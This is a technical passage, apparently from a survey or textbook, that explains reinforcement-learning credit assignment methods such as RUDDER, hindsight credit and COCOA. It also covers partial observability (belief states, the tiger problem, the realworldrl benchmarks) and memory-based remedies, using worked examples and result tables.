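Here $\hat g_t$ is the predicted return after step $t$, and the prediction before the first step is set to 0. The table shows a successful episode of the key game with a perfect predictor.

| Step | Event | Predicted return | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Episode starts | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
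| 5 | Agent picks up the key | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 6–49 | Agent walks | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | Agent opens the door | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Both reward columns add up to 1. If the agent had walked past the key, the prediction would have dropped from 0.4 to 0, and the new reward at step 5 would have been −0.4. The new rewards for picking up the key and for walking past it are the advantages of those two actions, and the agent now receives them immediately.

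The agent can also ignore later rewards when it learns the value of picking up the key, because they average 0. After the pickup, it gains 0.2 with probability 0.8 and loses 0.8 with probability 0.2. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that whenever the expected later rewards are 0, learning an action's value only requires averaging the immediate new reward. If the predictor is imperfect, the method adds the difference between the real return and the last prediction as an extra reward at the end. Every episode then keeps its original total, so the best policy doesn't change.

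The LSTM can fail to credit the key if the last frame of the game shows an open door. It could then predict the return from that frame alone and learn nothing about step 5, a problem that the paper calls "explaining away". RUDDER therefore feeds the LSTM the differences between consecutive steps, so it must remember the key to predict the return. In the Atari version, an additional training target encourages accurate predictions early in the episode.

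RUDDER also needs episodes with different returns. If the agent has never opened the door, every return is 0, the predictor outputs 0, and there is no reward to move. For Atari, the researchers kept up to 128 stretches of play in a buffer and favoured those with surprising or unusual returns. They started training the predictor only once the buffer held at least 32 stretches and the returns varied.

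### RUDDER's results

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested the method on a task in which only the first of many actions matters, because it decides whether the agent gets a bonus. Random events then add to or subtract from the score, and the agent receives the total at the end. The table gives the average number of episodes, over 100 trials, that each method needed before it reliably chose the better first action.

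| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

At a delay of 40 steps, Q-learning needed 466,531 episodes. At a delay of 50, Monte Carlo needed 73,243 and RUDDER about 3,900. The number of episodes RUDDER needed hardly changed with the delay, while Monte Carlo's rose almost sevenfold between 10 and 50 steps. The trials varied a lot, though, and at a delay of 20 the standard deviation for Monte Carlo was 19,149 episodes, nearly as large as its average.

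The paper suggests that the speed-up over Monte Carlo grows exponentially with the delay, but these numbers show slower growth. Monte Carlo's learning time grew by a factor of 2.1 when the delay rose from 10 to 20, but only 1.3 when it rose from 40 to 50. With exponential growth, the factor would have been the same for both increases.

Another experiment compared RUDDER with reward shaping on a grid task. If the agent began by moving up and then right, it lost 50 points immediately and gained 150 at step 20. Any other opening gained 50 points immediately and nothing later. Although the shaping potentials were built from RUDDER's own predictions, the original form of shaping needed at least 170,000 episodes, compared with about 187,000 for Q-learning without shaping and 1,000 to 1,200 for RUDDER. The best variant, in which the potential also depends on the action, needed about 36,000. Lin,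 Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* that shaping is weak in such tasks because it adds bonuses to the original reward without removing the late reward, which the agent still has to trace back to earlier actions.

The researchers then added RUDDER to PPO and trained the combined method on 52 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game and three random seeds. They singled out four games in which late rewards matter and difficult exploration matters less.

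| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |

Bowling gives a reward only at the end of each turn, which lasts about 200 frames. RUDDER moved that reward to the actions that steered the ball toward the pins. In Seaquest, it rewarded the submarine for surfacing to refill its oxygen, but RUDDER's score in that game was still far below the human tester's 42,055.

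Across all 52 games the benefit was much smaller. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and plain PPO in 23. With RUDDER, the score in Gopher fell from 102,916 to 23,367, and in Hero it fell by more than half because the predictor produced spurious rewards. RUDDER made no difference in Skiing, where the player gets no reward until the bottom of the slope. Pignatelli and colleagues list Skiing among the Atari games that test credit assignment. RUDDER also did not help in Montezuma's Revenge, where both versions scored 0 because neither found a reward.

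### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues work backward from the outcome. For an action $a$ in state $s$, they compare two probabilities. One is $\pi(a\mid s)$, the chance that the policy takes the action. The other is $h(a\mid s,s_k)$, the chance that the agent took the action, given that it later reached state $s_k$. Each later reward $R_k$ then contributes

$$\left(\frac{h(a\mid s,s_k)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1\right)\gamma^k R_k$$

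to the advantage of the action, where $k$ is the number of steps between them. If the action made no difference to reaching $s_k$, the two probabilities are equal and the reward drops out.

In the key game, the policy picks up the key with probability 0.5. Every agent that opened the door had the key, so $h$ is 1 for picking it up and 0 for walking past. Ignoring discounting, the door's reward gives a credit of +1 to picking up the key and −1 to walking past. The door opens in 40% of episodes, so the average credits over all episodes are 0.4 and −0.4, which are the correct advantages. If the agent also finds apples, equally often with or without the key, $h$ for the apple rewards is 0.5 for both actions, so the apples add no noise.

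One successful episode therefore updates both actions, including the one the agent didn't take. Learning $h$ is also ordinary supervised learning, because a network is given the state before an action and a later state, and predicts which action the agent took. Another version conditions on the return instead of a later state. It assumes that every action could have led to every possible return, which is false in the key game, where an agent without the key can never earn 1.

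The tests used three tiny problems, with 100 runs each, and the paper presents the results as learning curves:

- In a chain of five states, one action at each step jumped straight to the goal and the other moved one state forward, at a cost of 1 per step. When the policy rarely took the jump, ordinary estimates of its advantage from 1,000 episodes were poor, and the hindsight estimates stayed more accurate.
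- In a delayed-effect task, the first action led to a final reward of +1 or −1, after a series of states that all looked the same. Bootstrapping failed because it couldn't tell these states apart. Monte Carlo returns worked until the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 2 per step, as large as the gap between the two outcomes. The state version of the hindsight method coped best with noise, but the return version did no better than the ordinary policy gradient.
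- In a one-step choice between noisy rewards averaging 1 and 2, both versions learned faster than the ordinary policy gradient. When the researchers hid the resulting state, only the return version kept its lead.

Harutyunyan and colleagues left deep reinforcement learning to future work, and scaling up is hard partly because the method divides by $\pi$. If the policy takes an irrelevant action 1% of the time and the network estimates $h$ as 0.06 instead of 0.01, the action's credit is 5 when it should be 0. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning $h$ from limited data as an open problem, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also focuses on how hard it is to estimate the ratio.

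### Counterfactual credit

Conditioning on a later state can bring the noise back if that state contains too much detail. Suppose the agent in the key game can take a left or a right corridor to the door, and the left one leaves mud on its boots. Both routes work equally well. But when the agent opens the door with muddy boots, the state shows that it went left, so the left corridor gets positive credit. If its boots are clean, the right corridor gets positive credit instead. These errors cancel on average, but only after many episodes.

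In 2023, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, introduced counterfactual contribution analysis, or COCOA, which conditions on the reward, or on features that predict it, and leaves out the rest of the state. If $U$ stands for the rewarding event, the credit is

$$\frac{P(U\mid s,a)}{P(U\mid s)}-1$$

The formula compares the chance of the reward after a particular action with its chance under the policy as a whole. Both corridors give the same chance of opening the door, so both get 0, with or without mud. The key still gets 0.8/0.4 − 1 = 1. COCOA has to learn a model of these probabilities. Even with a perfect model, its estimates can become very noisy when immediate rewards are noisy.

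*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) separates skill from luck by learning to extract information from the rest of the episode that helps predict the return but doesn't depend on the action. For a heating controller, that could be the day's weather. Subtracting the return that is normal for that weather gives a fairer measure of the valve setting, because a good decision on a freezing day no longer looks bad. Pignatelli and colleagues report that this provably reduces the variance of the policy gradient.

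### Relabelling failures as successes

Hindsight experience replay, introduced in 2017, applies to tasks where the agent must reach a given goal. Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to a mark but leaves it 10 centimetres to the left, earning a reward of 0. The method stores the episode twice, once with the intended goal and once with the block's final position as the goal. The second copy counts as a success, so every episode produces at least one successful example. The value function, $Q(s,a,g)$, takes the goal as an additional input and learns from both copies.

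Relabelling needs an off-policy algorithm, because the agent was pursuing a different goal when it collected the data. It also helps only if learning to reach one goal teaches the network something about reaching others. This is true of nearby positions on a table but not of the final states of a combination lock, where learning to reach a wrong state gives little information about how to reach the rewarded one. Relabelling can also credit the agent's actions for outcomes caused by chance. If someone bumped the table, the relabelled copy still treats the block's final position as the result of the robot's push.

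Pignatelli and colleagues describe the method as a precursor of hindsight credit assignment and do not consider it a full answer to the credit problem. It gives the agent more successes to learn from, but the agent still relies on ordinary value learning to find out which actions led to them.

### What the evidence leaves open

Most of these results come from tables of states, small grids and games. Lin and colleagues tested their own successor to RUDDER on simulated robots and mazes. They created the delay artificially, hiding the reward that the simulator normally gives at each step and giving the agent the sum at the end. Their method cuts each episode in two at a random point and trains a network so that the rewards of the two parts add up to the total. It learned faster than earlier methods of this kind, but these totals are easier to learn from than many real outcomes because they were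 made by adding up rewards for individual steps. A patient's recovery might depend on a combination of treatments that no single step explains.

A predictor can also credit an action that is correlated with success but doesn't cause it. Suppose an early policy wandered and seldom found the key, while a later one usually found it and always turned left at the start, though the turn didn't help. A predictor trained on episodes from both would raise its estimate at the left turn, and RUDDER would reward the agent for turning left. Since the episode's total reward stays the same, an agent that also counts later rewards can recover. But most of RUDDER's speed comes from learning from the immediate reward alone, and an agent that learns this way may keep turning left.

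In their survey, Pignatelli and colleagues found that the field has no agreed definition of credit and no account of what optimal credit would be. Few papers connect credit with formal theories of causation. Methods like RUDDER consistently improved on their baselines but lacked proofs that they assign credit better than bootstrapping does. The researchers also found no fair comparison of all the methods on the same tasks, and they found that code was often hard to run.

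Credit assignment methods are hard to evaluate because most benchmarks also test exploration. An agent that fails to open the door may never have found the key, or may have found it and failed to connect it with the door. In a version of the key game with apples, the easy reward from apples can also swamp the reward for the door in the total score, so Pignatelli and colleagues prefer to count how often the agent opens the door. They explain that researchers deliberately made credit easy to assign in early deep reinforcement learning tasks so that they could work on other problems, which is why credit methods rarely stand out on the standard benchmarks.

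Researchers have since made some progress on the definition. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests methods against five criteria. COCOA meets the requirement that actions with no causal effect get no credit. It fails the requirements that every action with an effect gets some credit, that credit grows with the size of the effect, and that the credits add up to the return. The first failure can occur in the key game. Once the policy always picks up the key, the chance of opening the door given that action equals the overall chance, so picking up the key gets no credit even though the door can't open without it. The paper proposes a competing method, so its comparison may be biased. Small tests also remain common. For example, *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) checks for causes by counting how often events occur, which is exact when the states fit in a table but hard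 to extend beyond that.

### What practitioners use instead

The experiments behind RUDDER, hindsight credit assignment and Lin and colleagues' method all took place in simulation, and there seems to be no published case of a working product that relies on any of them. (Researchers have begun to adapt hindsight credit to language-model agents, as in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).)

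Developers of working systems more often arrange the task so that credit is easy to assign, for example by writing a reward that arrives at almost every step. Lin and colleagues call this the obvious solution, but it requires knowledge of the task and has to be redone for the next one. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) adds that too much shaping can divert the agent from its original task. HeartSteps, the activity program that Gazi and colleagues describe, made credit easier to assign in the field by using a reward that arrived within 30 minutes of each decision.

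Developers can also choose short tasks or shorten longer ones, as in most of the successes in Tang and colleagues' survey of robots. They can shorten a task by having the policy issue several actions at once, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, or by using n-step updates. The evidence that chunks help with long delays is less mature. Li, Park and Levine, for example, tested theirs on simulated tasks. All these choices limit what the agent can learn. A recommender trained on the next click gets clear credit for each choice, but it won't discover that a choice made today causes a user to leave next month.

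## Why hidden state makes reinforcement learning harder

Methods for assigning credit work best when the agent can tell which situation it is in, and often it can't. A heating controller may read 16°C whether or not someone has left a window open, although the best valve setting depends on the window. Hidden state like this makes it harder to choose actions, learn their values and explore. In the worst case, an agent needs exponentially many episodes to learn a task with only two hidden states.

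### Belief states

The usual model of such tasks is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. As in a fully visible task, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. But the agent receives an observation instead of the state itself, and the probability of that observation depends on the state the agent has just reached and the action that led there.

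A *belief state* $b$ gives the probability of each possible state, given everything the agent has observed so far. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, update it after each step with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\,\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

Here $b$ is the belief before action $a$, and $b'$ is the belief after the agent has acted and received observation $o$. $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, so the sum gives the probability that the agent is now in $s'$, before accounting for the observation. $O(o\mid s',a)$ is the probability of receiving that observation in $s'$, so multiplying by it raises the belief in states where the observation is more likely. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it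 makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a corridor has four squares in a row from west to east. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move goes the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way otherwise, and an agent that walks into the wall at either end stays put. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the three plain squares. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, its probabilities of being on the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another such move they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure that it is on the fourth square, although every square it has seen looked the same.

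The belief state contains everything in the agent's history that could help it decide. An agent that knows its belief can therefore treat it as the state and solve an ordinary, fully visible problem. But even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs, and the formula requires $T$ and $O$, which a learning agent usually doesn't know.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the model with a small game in which an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the one with the tiger gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again.

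At the start, each door is equally likely to hide the tiger. One sound from the left raises the belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.85. A second sound from the left raises it to

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}\approx 0.97$$

while a sound from the right would return it to 0.5. If the agent believes with probability $b$ that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door earns $10b-100(1-b)=110b-100$ on average.

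| Lead in sounds for one side | Belief | Expected reward from opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

With one step left, the agent should open a door rather than listen if $110b-100$ is greater than −1, where $b$ is its belief that the door is safe. This requires $b$ to be above 0.90, which takes two agreeing sounds. With two steps left, the agent should listen first however sure it is, because opening a door moves the tiger and leaves the agent with one action and no information about where the tiger is.

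When the game goes on indefinitely, the best rule Kaelbling and colleagues found is to listen until one side leads by two sounds. Waiting for a lead of three makes each opening safer but delays the next prize. A lead of two takes about 2.7 listens on average and earns about 1.08 per step, while a lead of three takes about 4.2 listens and earns 0.98. If the sounds are right only 65% of the time, the best rule is to wait for a lead of five, which takes about 15 listens.

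### When different situations look alike

An agent that responds only to its latest observation must choose actions with the same probabilities in every situation that looks the same. In the tiger problem, such an agent can use only the last sound, so its belief about where the tiger is never exceeds 0.85, and opening a door loses at least 6.5 on average. Its best policy is to listen forever and lose 1 per step.

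Choosing at random can help an agent without memory. Suppose two rooms look identical, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that always tries the left never gets out of the second room. One that flips a coin each time gets out of either room in two tries on average, and one that remembers its failed try needs at most two. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, included random policies when searching for solutions to this kind of problem. However, according to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Littman showed that finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

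Hidden state also corrupts value learning. Suppose a left turn at a junction leads through a grey corridor to a reward of 1, and a right turn leads through an identical corridor to a reward of −1. A value network that sees only the current observation must assign both corridors the same value. If the agent turns each way equally often, that value settles at 0, and bootstrapping makes both turns look equally good. If the agent turns left 90% of the time, the corridor's value rises to 0.8, and so does the estimate for the right turn, even though it always leads to −1.

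A Monte Carlo return doesn't have this problem, because it follows each episode to its end and gives 1 for the left turn and −1 for the right. Harutyunyan and colleagues found the same contrast in their delayed-effect task. *Learning Policies with External Memory* likewise reports that Q-learning often performs poorly under partial observability because it assumes that the observation is the full state, while methods that give more weight to the total reward, such as sarsa(λ), often do very well.

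A difference between the two kinds of estimate can reveal hidden state. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) compares two value functions that use different settings of $\lambda$, the parameter that moves a target from bootstrapping towards the Monte Carlo return. The paper proves that the difference is zero when the agent observes the full state, and almost always above zero in a broad class of partially observable problems. At the junction, the two extreme settings of $\lambda$ give values of 0 and 1 for the left turn.

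Finally, an agent may have to act to find out what state it is in. In the tiger problem, an untrained agent that listens once and then opens a door at random gets an average reward of −46, compared with −45 if it doesn't listen. It therefore has a reason to stop listening before it has learned what the sounds mean. To discover that listening helps, it has to try a whole sequence (listen, remember, listen again, open the door away from the sound), as with a combination lock. Most real actions both change the world and provide information. For example, a heating controller that opens the valves fully for ten minutes warms the room, and it can also infer from the temperature whether a window is open.

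In supervised learning, an unseen variable mostly adds noise to the label. A network that predicts a building's fuel use without knowing whether the windows are open learns the average over both cases. For a squared-error loss, that average is the best possible prediction from the available inputs, and more data bring the network closer to it. Its predictions become less accurate if people start leaving windows open more often after training. A reinforcement learning agent can cause this kind of shift itself, because its policy affects how often each hidden state accompanies a given observation.

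### The cost of planning and learning

Even an agent that knows $T$ and $O$ exactly may be unable to compute the best policy. A plan for $t$ steps is a tree that specifies a first action, then a next action for each possible observation, and so on. In the tiger problem, with three actions and two sounds, such a tree has $2^t-1$ decision points, so there are $3^{2^t-1}$ possible trees. That is 27 for two steps, about 14 million for four and about 600 trillion for five.

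Most of these trees are never the best choice, whatever the agent believes, so an algorithm can discard them. With two steps left, only five of the 27 remain. This pruning makes the tiger problem easy to solve, but Kaelbling and colleagues reported that even their improved exact algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

The difficulty is unavoidable in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning with hidden state over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers believe that such problems take exponential time in the worst case. When the state is fully observable, planning with a table of states takes only polynomial time.

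Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that the general problem is undecidable over an infinite horizon, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether a policy exists that achieves a given return. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, some of these problems have no optimal policy with a finite memory, because the agent would have to keep a count with no upper limit. Discounting helps because a long enough finite plan then comes as close as desired to the best return.

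Hidden state also increases the experience a learning agent needs, because the agent doesn't know $T$ and $O$. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a combination lock with only two states per step, "good" and "bad". The agent starts in the good state and stays there as long as it takes the correct action at each step. One mistake moves it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. The two states look the same until the end, when only the good one gives a reward.

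If a light showed the current state, the agent would need about 20 episodes to learn a 20-step lock, as with the earlier lock that rewarded every correct action. Without the light, it again has to try complete sequences, about half a million of them on average. The earlier lock had about a million states when drawn as a tree, but this one has a tiny table of states. Hiding a single yes-or-no fact accounts for the entire difference between 20 episodes and half a million.

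### When observations reveal enough

The lock is hard because its observations contain no information. Liu and colleagues use the *weakly revealing* condition to specify how much information is enough. At each step, the observation probabilities form a table with one column per state and one row per observation. The condition requires the $S$-th largest singular value of this table, where $S$ is the number of states, to be at least some positive number $\alpha$. In effect, any two separate groups of states must produce different patterns of observations, however the probabilities within each group are divided.

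The sounds in the tiger problem give a simple example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.85 & 0.15\\ 0.15 & 0.85\end{pmatrix}$$

The smaller of its two singular values is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. If listening is right 65% of the time, the value is 0.3, and if it is right half the time, the value is 0 and the sounds are useless. An observation therefore only has to give some evidence about the state, and the agent can accumulate that evidence.

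Under this condition, Liu and colleagues proved that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, and with $1/\alpha$. Their algorithm keeps every model of the environment that explains the data almost as well as the best one. In each episode it picks the model that predicts the highest achievable return, follows the best policy for that model, and uses the result to rule out more models. If the predicted return was too high, the episode provides evidence against the model.

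Sometimes an agent needs several observations in a row to identify the hidden state. One temperature reading doesn't reveal an open window, but a few readings with the valves fully open probably do. Liu and colleagues extended their result to tasks in which $m$ consecutive observations distinguish the states. The number of episodes needed then grows with $A^m$, where $A$ is the number of actions, and they proved that this kind of growth is unavoidable. With two actions, this factor is 8 for three observations and about a million for 20.

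These results limit how much data an agent needs but give little information about computing time. A simple version of the algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with $HS^2A+HSO$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $O$ the number of possible observations. For 10 states, 2 actions, 10 observations and 20 steps, that sum is 6,000. In 2022, Golowich and colleagues found a much faster planning method under a very similar condition, but it requires a known model. Designers also can't easily check the condition on a real system. Still, the theory supports adding a sensor, which many engineers would do anyway. A contact switch on the window would remove the controller's problem.

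### Hidden state from too few training environments

An agent can face hidden state even when its observations contain the full state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, it would do better to look through the windows. The otters' location is partly hidden from the robot because its limited training leaves it unsure how to read a new map.

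Ghosh and colleagues call this the *epistemic POMDP*, after epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. The hidden part of the state is which environment the agent is in, out of all those consistent with its training. They proved that an agent's average return in new environments equals its return in this POMDP if its initial assumptions about possible environments are correct. The best policy for new environments generally needs memory, because what happens early in an episode shows which environment the agent is in. Without memory, the best policy may have to choose actions at random.

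They tested this on a task close to ordinary image classification. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1 and the agent tries again with the same picture, while a correct guess ends the episode. The DQN agent learned to give one fixed answer for each picture, so when it was wrong about a new picture, it repeated that answer at every step. Two other agents did better on new pictures, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that tried the labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training.

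Suppose the agent thinks a new picture has an 80% chance of showing a shirt and a 20% chance of showing a coat. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no limit on the episode's length, always answering "shirt" has an expected return of 0.2 × (−100) = −20. Answering "shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat" has an expected return of −0.2. The best policy without memory guesses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. It answers "shirt" two-thirds of the time and has an expected return of about −0.8.

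A supervised classifier with the same doubts should answer "shirt", since it has only one try. Choosing the best answer on the training data therefore works well in supervised learning but can fail badly in reinforcement learning. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a policy optimal in one plausible environment can do arbitrarily worse in new environments than the best policy for the epistemic POMDP. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere doesn't reliably fix this, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent is in each situation.

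Their remedy, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training environments and penalises each one for differing from a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. They compared it with PPO on four Procgen games, training on 200 levels and testing on the full range. LEEP scored higher on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell below the untrained policy's during training, and LEEP avoided this decline. The results support the idea but don't show how much it would help elsewhere, because the researchers chose games where earlier work had found a large gap between training and test scores. They also acknowledge that four policies only roughly represent all plausible environments.

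The argument implies that even an agent with perfect sensors faces partial observability when it is deployed in a new building, on a new robot or with a new group of users, because each will differ from the training cases in ways the agent can discover only by acting.

### Hidden state in real systems

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues consider almost all real systems partially observable. Besides motor wear and users' moods, their examples include buildup inside a pipe and whether a user noticed a recommendation. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, add objects that block the view and opponents' unknown intentions.

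Hidden state often looks like something else. A failing sensor looks like noise, a pump losing efficiency looks like a changing environment, and small differences between robots of the same model look like random variation.

Latency also hides state. If a command takes three steps to reach the motors, the robot's next movement depends on commands already on their way. The agent issued those commands, but without memory it has no record of them. If observations arrive late, the agent receives the robot's earlier position and has to infer the current one.

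### The realworldrl experiments

In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured these effects in simulation using a set of tasks called realworldrl-suite. They trained two of the strongest agents of the time, D4PG and DMPO, to swing up and balance a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Both agents learn to predict returns. D4PG's policy outputs a single action for each observation, while DMPO's chooses actions at random, and training makes those with higher predicted returns more likely. The researchers ran each setting with five random seeds for 30,000 episodes per run and generally reported the average return over the last 100 episodes.

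To test delays, they held back observations or actions by up to 20 steps and rewards by up to 100. Delaying observations or actions did similar damage, and performance dropped quickly as either delay grew. Delaying rewards did much less harm. On most tasks the return fell significantly only when the delay reached 100 steps, but the humanoid's performance deteriorated quickly.

This is one of the few direct comparisons between hidden state and late rewards, and hidden state hurt performance more. However, the tasks give a reward at almost every step, and walking is repetitive, so a reward that arrives 20 steps late probably still resembles the current one. The result is therefore little evidence about tasks with a single reward at the end.

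The researchers also simulated faulty sensors, which either got stuck at their last value or dropped out and reported zero. They varied the probability of a fault up to 70% and its length up to 50 steps. Both faults clearly lowered the final return. Although the agent loses the same information in both cases, stuck sensors did less damage than dropped ones at low fault rates, probably because an old reading is usually closer to the truth than zero. Irrelevant inputs did little harm. When the researchers added up to 100 inputs of random noise, the agents still reached their best performance on every task except the humanoid, though sometimes more slowly.

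Another set of tests changed the bodies, for example by making the pole or the robot's legs longer. A D4PG policy trained on the standard body often failed completely on a changed one. When the body varied from episode to episode during training, the agents learned more slowly, and the slowdown grew with the range of variation. In some runs the change built up gradually and then reset, to imitate wear followed by repair.

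Finally, they combined the difficulties at three levels. The easy level delayed observations and actions by 3 steps each and rewards by 10. It also added slight noise, 10 irrelevant inputs, small changes to the body (except on the humanoid) and a 1% chance of sensor faults lasting one step. The medium level used delays of 6, 6 and 20 steps, and the hard level used 9, 9 and 40, with the other difficulties increased as well. The table shows the average return, out of a maximum of 1,000.

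| Task | Agent | No added difficulty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | D4PG | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Cart and pole | DMPO | 859 | 464 | 156 | 138 |
| Two-legged walker | D4PG | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Two-legged walker | DMPO | 978 | 474 | 65 | 63 |
| Four-legged robot | D4PG | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Four-legged robot | DMPO | 998 | 568 | 180 | 145 |
| Humanoid | D4PG | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |
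| Humanoid | DMPO | 788 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the easy level, each difficulty alone had left the agents close to their best performance, but together they cut the return by about half on the cart and the walker and made the humanoid almost useless. Part of the reason may be that delays add up. If observations arrive 3 steps late and actions take effect 3 steps late, the agent's response takes effect 6 steps after the state it observed. The four-legged robot held up best, probably because it is the most stable of the four.

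Learning from logs gave similar results. The researchers recorded data from partly trained agents at the easy level and trained new agents on the recordings alone. On the cart and the walker, the new agents did not reach a reasonable level of performance. On the four-legged robot, one offline method learned a usable but mediocre policy, and an offline version of D4PG failed. On the humanoid, the original agent performed too poorly to produce useful recordings.

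The table combines hidden state with other difficulties, such as noise and delayed rewards, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues didn't remove them one at a time to see which mattered most. Both agents date from 2018 and had no memory, and the researchers presented the scores as a starting point for better methods. It is unclear how newer agents such as DreamerV3 would do on the combined tasks, so the scores mainly show what agents of that period could handle.

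### Separating hidden state from other difficulties

A low score on a partially observable task doesn't prove that missing information caused it. Tao and colleagues examined a popular test that hides either the positions or the speeds of a simulated robot's joints. On most of the tasks, agents with recurrent networks, which have a memory, did better with these inputs hidden than memoryless agents did with the full state. Something other than missing information therefore seems to have held the agents back on those tasks. The number of copies of the environment running in parallel and the width of the network also changed the results considerably.

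Tao and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that are *memory improvable*, meaning that an agent scores higher when it receives more of the state and everything else stays about the same. In the game Battleship, their example, an agent at the lowest level learns only whether its last shot hit. At the next level, it sees a grid of all its past hits and misses, which is everything a perfect memory could provide. At the highest level, it also sees the enemy ships, which no amount of memory could reveal.

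The first column of the realworldrl table shows the highest scores, because the agents there saw the current state without delays or faults. Even an agent with a perfect memory might not reach those scores at the easy level, where noise and faults permanently destroy some information. The drop from 934 to 103 on the humanoid therefore doesn't show how much of the loss a memory could recover.

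## Memory and privileged training as answers to hidden state

An agent can often use earlier observations to infer what its current one leaves out. Designers can include the recent history in the policy's input or train a network to summarise it. If they have a simulator, they can also use the true state during training to teach a network what to infer from the history.

### Stacking recent observations

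The simplest way to give an agent memory is to add recent history to its input. DQN received the last four frames of an Atari game at every decision, because a single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Adding the agent's last few commands handles latency in the same way, by letting it account for commands that have not yet reached the motors.

Stacking recent observations is a sensible first thing to try because it needs no new kind of network, but the agent has no record of anything before the fixed window. If a heating controller reads the temperature every fifteen minutes, four readings span only 45 minutes. A day-long window would include more history, but the network would then have to find the few useful readings among 96.

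### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers of fixed size and updates it at every step:

$$m_t=f(m_{t-1},\,o_t,\,a_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is the memory, $o_t$ the new observation and $a_{t-1}$ the previous action. The policy chooses its action based on $m_t$. Training adjusts $f$ along with the policy, so the network learns to store whatever helps it earn reward. Ideally $m_t$ would hold everything useful in the belief state, which is often very little. In the tiger problem, where the best rule is to listen until one side leads by two sounds, the memory needs to hold only the current lead, which resets to zero when the agent opens a door.

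The LSTM, the network that RUDDER uses to predict returns, controls its memory with *gates*:

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,\tilde c_t$$

The stored value $c_t$ is the sum of the old value, weighted by the forget gate $f_t$, and a new candidate $\tilde c_t$, weighted by the input gate $i_t$. The network recomputes both gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, at each step. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, about 8% of a stored value survives 250 steps and less than a millionth survives 1,500. The training signal that would teach the network to store the value fades at the same rate as it passes back through those steps.

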